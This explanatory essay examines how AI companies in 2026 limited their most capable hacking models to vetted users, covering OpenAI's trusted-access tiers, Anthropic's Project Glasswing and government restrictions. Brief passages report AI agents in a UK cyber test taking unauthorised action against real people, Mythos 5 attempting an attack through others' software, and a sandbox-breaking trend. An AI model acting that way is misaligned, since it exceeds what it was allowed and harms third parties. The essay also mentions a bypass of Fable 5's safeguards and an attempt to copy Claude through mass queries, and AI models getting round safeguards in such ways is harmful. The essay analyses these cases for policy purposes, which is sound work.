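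Sora came close to this design by accident. People in the United States and Canada needed invitations at first, but when OpenAI brought the app to Japan and South Korea in late October 2025, people there could join without one for a limited time, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). OpenAI had already promised to change its copyright policy by then, so any difference between the countries could have come from the policy rather than the invitation requirement.

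## Access limited to vetted users

Unlike a waitlist, vetted access can permanently keep out people who plan to do harm, because the company checks each applicant's identity and purpose. In 2026 this became a common way to release the most capable models, mainly because they had become very good at breaking into computer systems.

Filters alone handle hacking requests badly, because a programmer who wants to fix weaknesses in code and a criminal who wants to exploit them may make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason to judge the user as well as the request.

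### How vetting works

In OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, security professionals verify their identity and OpenAI decides whether to approve them. Filters block fewer requests from approved users, who can then use the model to look for flaws, take apart malicious software and check that a repair works. They still have to follow OpenAI's rules, and the filters still block requests to steal passwords, spread malicious software or attack other people's systems. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required stronger login security for individuals with the most permissive access, presumably because attackers would want to steal their accounts.

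OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with requests about a flaw that was already public:

| Access | Who gets it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refused to write attack code and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for the flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Wrote the attack code and a test server to try it on, but wouldn't use it on a live system |
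| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stricter checks | Built a tool for testing the attack on a live system |

OpenAI didn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It trained the model mainly to refuse less, and in return it limits users to approved purposes and monitors them for misuse. Monitoring can catch people an identity check would miss, such as an employee who was honest when vetted but later turns to crime. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for biology and argues that controlling access gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

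Suppose 100,000 people want a model's full hacking abilities and 100 of them are criminals. If a company that vets them approves 80 percent of the honest applicants and 10 percent of the criminals, 79,920 honest users and ten criminals get access. The share of criminals falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But the company also turns away 19,980 honest people, or 222 for each criminal it rejects. Wikis suffered a similar loss when they began to require accounts, though here the rejected applicants can still use the ordinary version. The ten criminals who get through are probably among the most skilled, so the damage would fall by less than 90 percent.

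### From a pilot to a standard release

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It also set aside $10 million of free use for teams with a record of fixing security flaws.

On 7 April, Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic (2026) judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Independent tests soon confirmed that the model could carry out attacks, whereas the danger that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 never clearly appeared.

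On 9 June, Anthropic then released one model as two products. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed requests on some risky subjects to a less capable model. A small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. Under 5 percent of sessions triggered Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, this was reportedly because Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic developed a system to detect and block such bypasses, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

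OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the same concern before its release. On 26 June the company limited the model to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked it to delay a wider release. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI accepted the limit for a few weeks but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

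In September, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely but limit its most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The company admitted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

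By November, dividing access this way had become routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that everyone can use as Fable 5.2 and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use as Mythos 5.2.

The public version had also become less restrictive. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they stopped too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 then blocked 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones, which would mean that most of the requests the older filters blocked were harmless.

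### What defenders fixed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners with early access found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in about a month. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but its figure is still some of the best evidence for the head start because it counts repairs and not just discoveries.

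Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which has public code and often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The figures below come from its progress report of 22 May, a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, and Garrity's later audit of Anthropic's records, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
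|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Confirmed fixed | 97 | 202 or 421, depending on which of Anthropic's counts is right |

The delay came from the human work of confirming each flaw, writing a report, designing a repair and getting users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. At roughly 500 reports a month, Anthropic would need almost four years to report the remaining findings, although many are minor and some will prove false.

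Repairs were faster where a company owned the code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Early access therefore helped most where the people who received the model could also make the repairs. Volunteers who already had a backlog of reports gained much less from Anthropic's discoveries.

It is also hard to tell how many of the findings mattered. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 91 percent to be real flaws, but only 62 percent to be high or critical. Garrity found a wider gap in Anthropic's later records. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical, and the maintainers who fixed or assessed the same findings agreed on only 51.3 percent.

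Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also doubts Anthropic's claim that about nine in ten findings are real. Anthropic's public record listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. The withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 55 percent of those with a final outcome but only 9 percent of all findings in the record. Dismissing a false report usually takes less time than repairing a real flaw, so false reports will be overrepresented in early results. The share of real findings won't be clear until maintainers have dealt with the remaining ones.

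These figures don't show what defenders would have found without special access. According to Axios' *Scoop*, researchers at the security company Aisle showed in April that widely available models could already find some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. A fair test would give the same code to two similar teams, one using the restricted model and the other using the best public model, and count the serious flaws each team repaired in a month.

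### How restricted abilities got out

The bypass that Amazon found in June exposed a weakness in releasing one model as two products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains some of the abilities reserved for vetted users. Vetting users more carefully would not have helped, because someone using the bypass does not have to apply.

The importance of this bypass is disputed. Anthropic called it narrow and maintained that other public models gave attackers just as much help. Alex Stamos, the security expert who had advised Zoom in 2020, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that the research revealed no new risk. He works for an AI security company, so he isn't a complete outsider, but he had no obvious reason to defend Anthropic. The bypass is better evidence that such a division can fail than that this failure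 was dangerous.

Competitors can also try to copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of attempting this through almost 29 million exchanges with Claude. Vetting would make it harder to collect that many answers from a restricted model, but not from the public one.

Some danger comes from the model rather than the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a company could choose, so no identity check would have prevented this. Better isolation of the test and closer monitoring of the agents reduced the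 risk of another such incident.

### How long the lead lasted

In April, AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no staff defending it and little protection, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

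Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By 30 April, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could also complete the simulated attack. On a separate set of very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. That difference could easily be chance with so few attempts, but the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation.

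Epoch AI notes that sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because the equally capable GPT-5.5 reached the public without a catastrophe. They may be right, but this is weak evidence, because the public got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on and criminals may need time to learn how to use a new tool. The lack of a catastrophe is equally weak evidence that Project Glasswing prevented one.

For defenders, the more important date is when anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned that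 its estimate might not hold for the unusually large jump in ability that spring.

A gap of four to seven months is long enough to fix a reported flaw if someone has time to work on it. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But the gap is too short to deal with 26,153 findings at the rate flaws were being handled in 2026. A longer head start would have helped, and so would more people to check and repair the flaws.

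AISI's December results show how quickly a restriction can become outdated. Five months earlier, the US government had wanted only about 20 customers to have GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested models on a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

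GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An attacker with that model and no safeguards could afford to try many networks. But the test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the public version's safeguards.

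### Who gets to decide

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are already powerful. *Proposal*, a forum post, recommends that all leading AI companies give a standard group of organisations early access to new models. A critic replied that companies would in practice trust whoever large institutions vouched for. Those institutions would gain tools that their smaller rivals and the people they might attack lacked. The critic also expected skilled attackers to learn to pass the checks, while busy defenders might not bother to apply.

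The post's author answered that two or three months of early access is only a small advantage, and that a company can watch a few dozen organisations much more easily than the whole public. The author also cited security clearances as proof that vetting can work. But as the critic pointed out, clearances involve far deeper investigation of each person. A few months is also a large part of the time before the next model appears.

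The defence of limiting access to vetted users works best when their exclusive access is temporary. By November, Anthropic was offering Mythos and Fable side by side, which looks more like a lasting division than a head start. The advantage would stay small only if the public version caught up within a few months.

Both companies have responded to the concern about favouritism by admitting more organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should be broad but "scale with trust". Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and access to the model through a security product. Wider access is fairer, but it also gives the company more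 accounts to check and monitor, and more that criminals could steal.

Restricted access also makes a company's claims harder to test. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it while almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and the software industry has long given developers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. These reasons justify secrecy about individual flaws, but they don't explain why Anthropic's own totals disagree. AISI's tests give outsiders independent evidence of what the models can do, but not of how much the vetted users have repaired.

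Government control raises a different problem. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the Trump administration was deciding "company by company" who could use a new model, without a law or a clear process. An executive order in June had set up a framework for security reviews of up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials hadn't finished the details. The administration cited national security to justify its involvement, and a government may know about threats that a company can't see. A published standard and a deadline would let the government act on that knowledge without choosing customers one at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a more consistent process, though faster approvals would also benefit them commercially.

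### Harms among ordinary users

Vetting works best when a few people could do great damage and the company can recognise them by who they are or what they want. It is much less suited to preventing emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can affect people with ordinary purposes and may harm the vetted users themselves. Because this dependence develops slowly, the original application would not reveal it.

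A company could try to screen for vulnerable people instead of dangerous ones, but it would make many mistakes. OpenAI estimated that 150 in every 100,000 users show signs of suicide or self-harm in a given week. If a questionnaire identified 80 percent of those 150 and wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else, it would flag 120 people at risk and almost 5,000 others. Excluding everyone it flagged would be unfair, and those at risk might move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. An age check is more practical because people can prove their age, but most adults who might become dependent would pass it.

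Spending half an hour vetting each of 800 million users would take 400 million hours, or a year's work for about 200,000 people. Software could check identity documents much faster, but judging whether someone is likely to become dependent would require sensitive questions that many people would refuse to answer or answer falsely.

The vetting programmes of 2026 cover cybersecurity and biology, and they make it easier for a company to release the rest of a model to everyone at once. Fable 5.2 had no vetting requirement for ordinary users, so the checks on Mythos did not slow the arrival of people who might come to depend on Fable.
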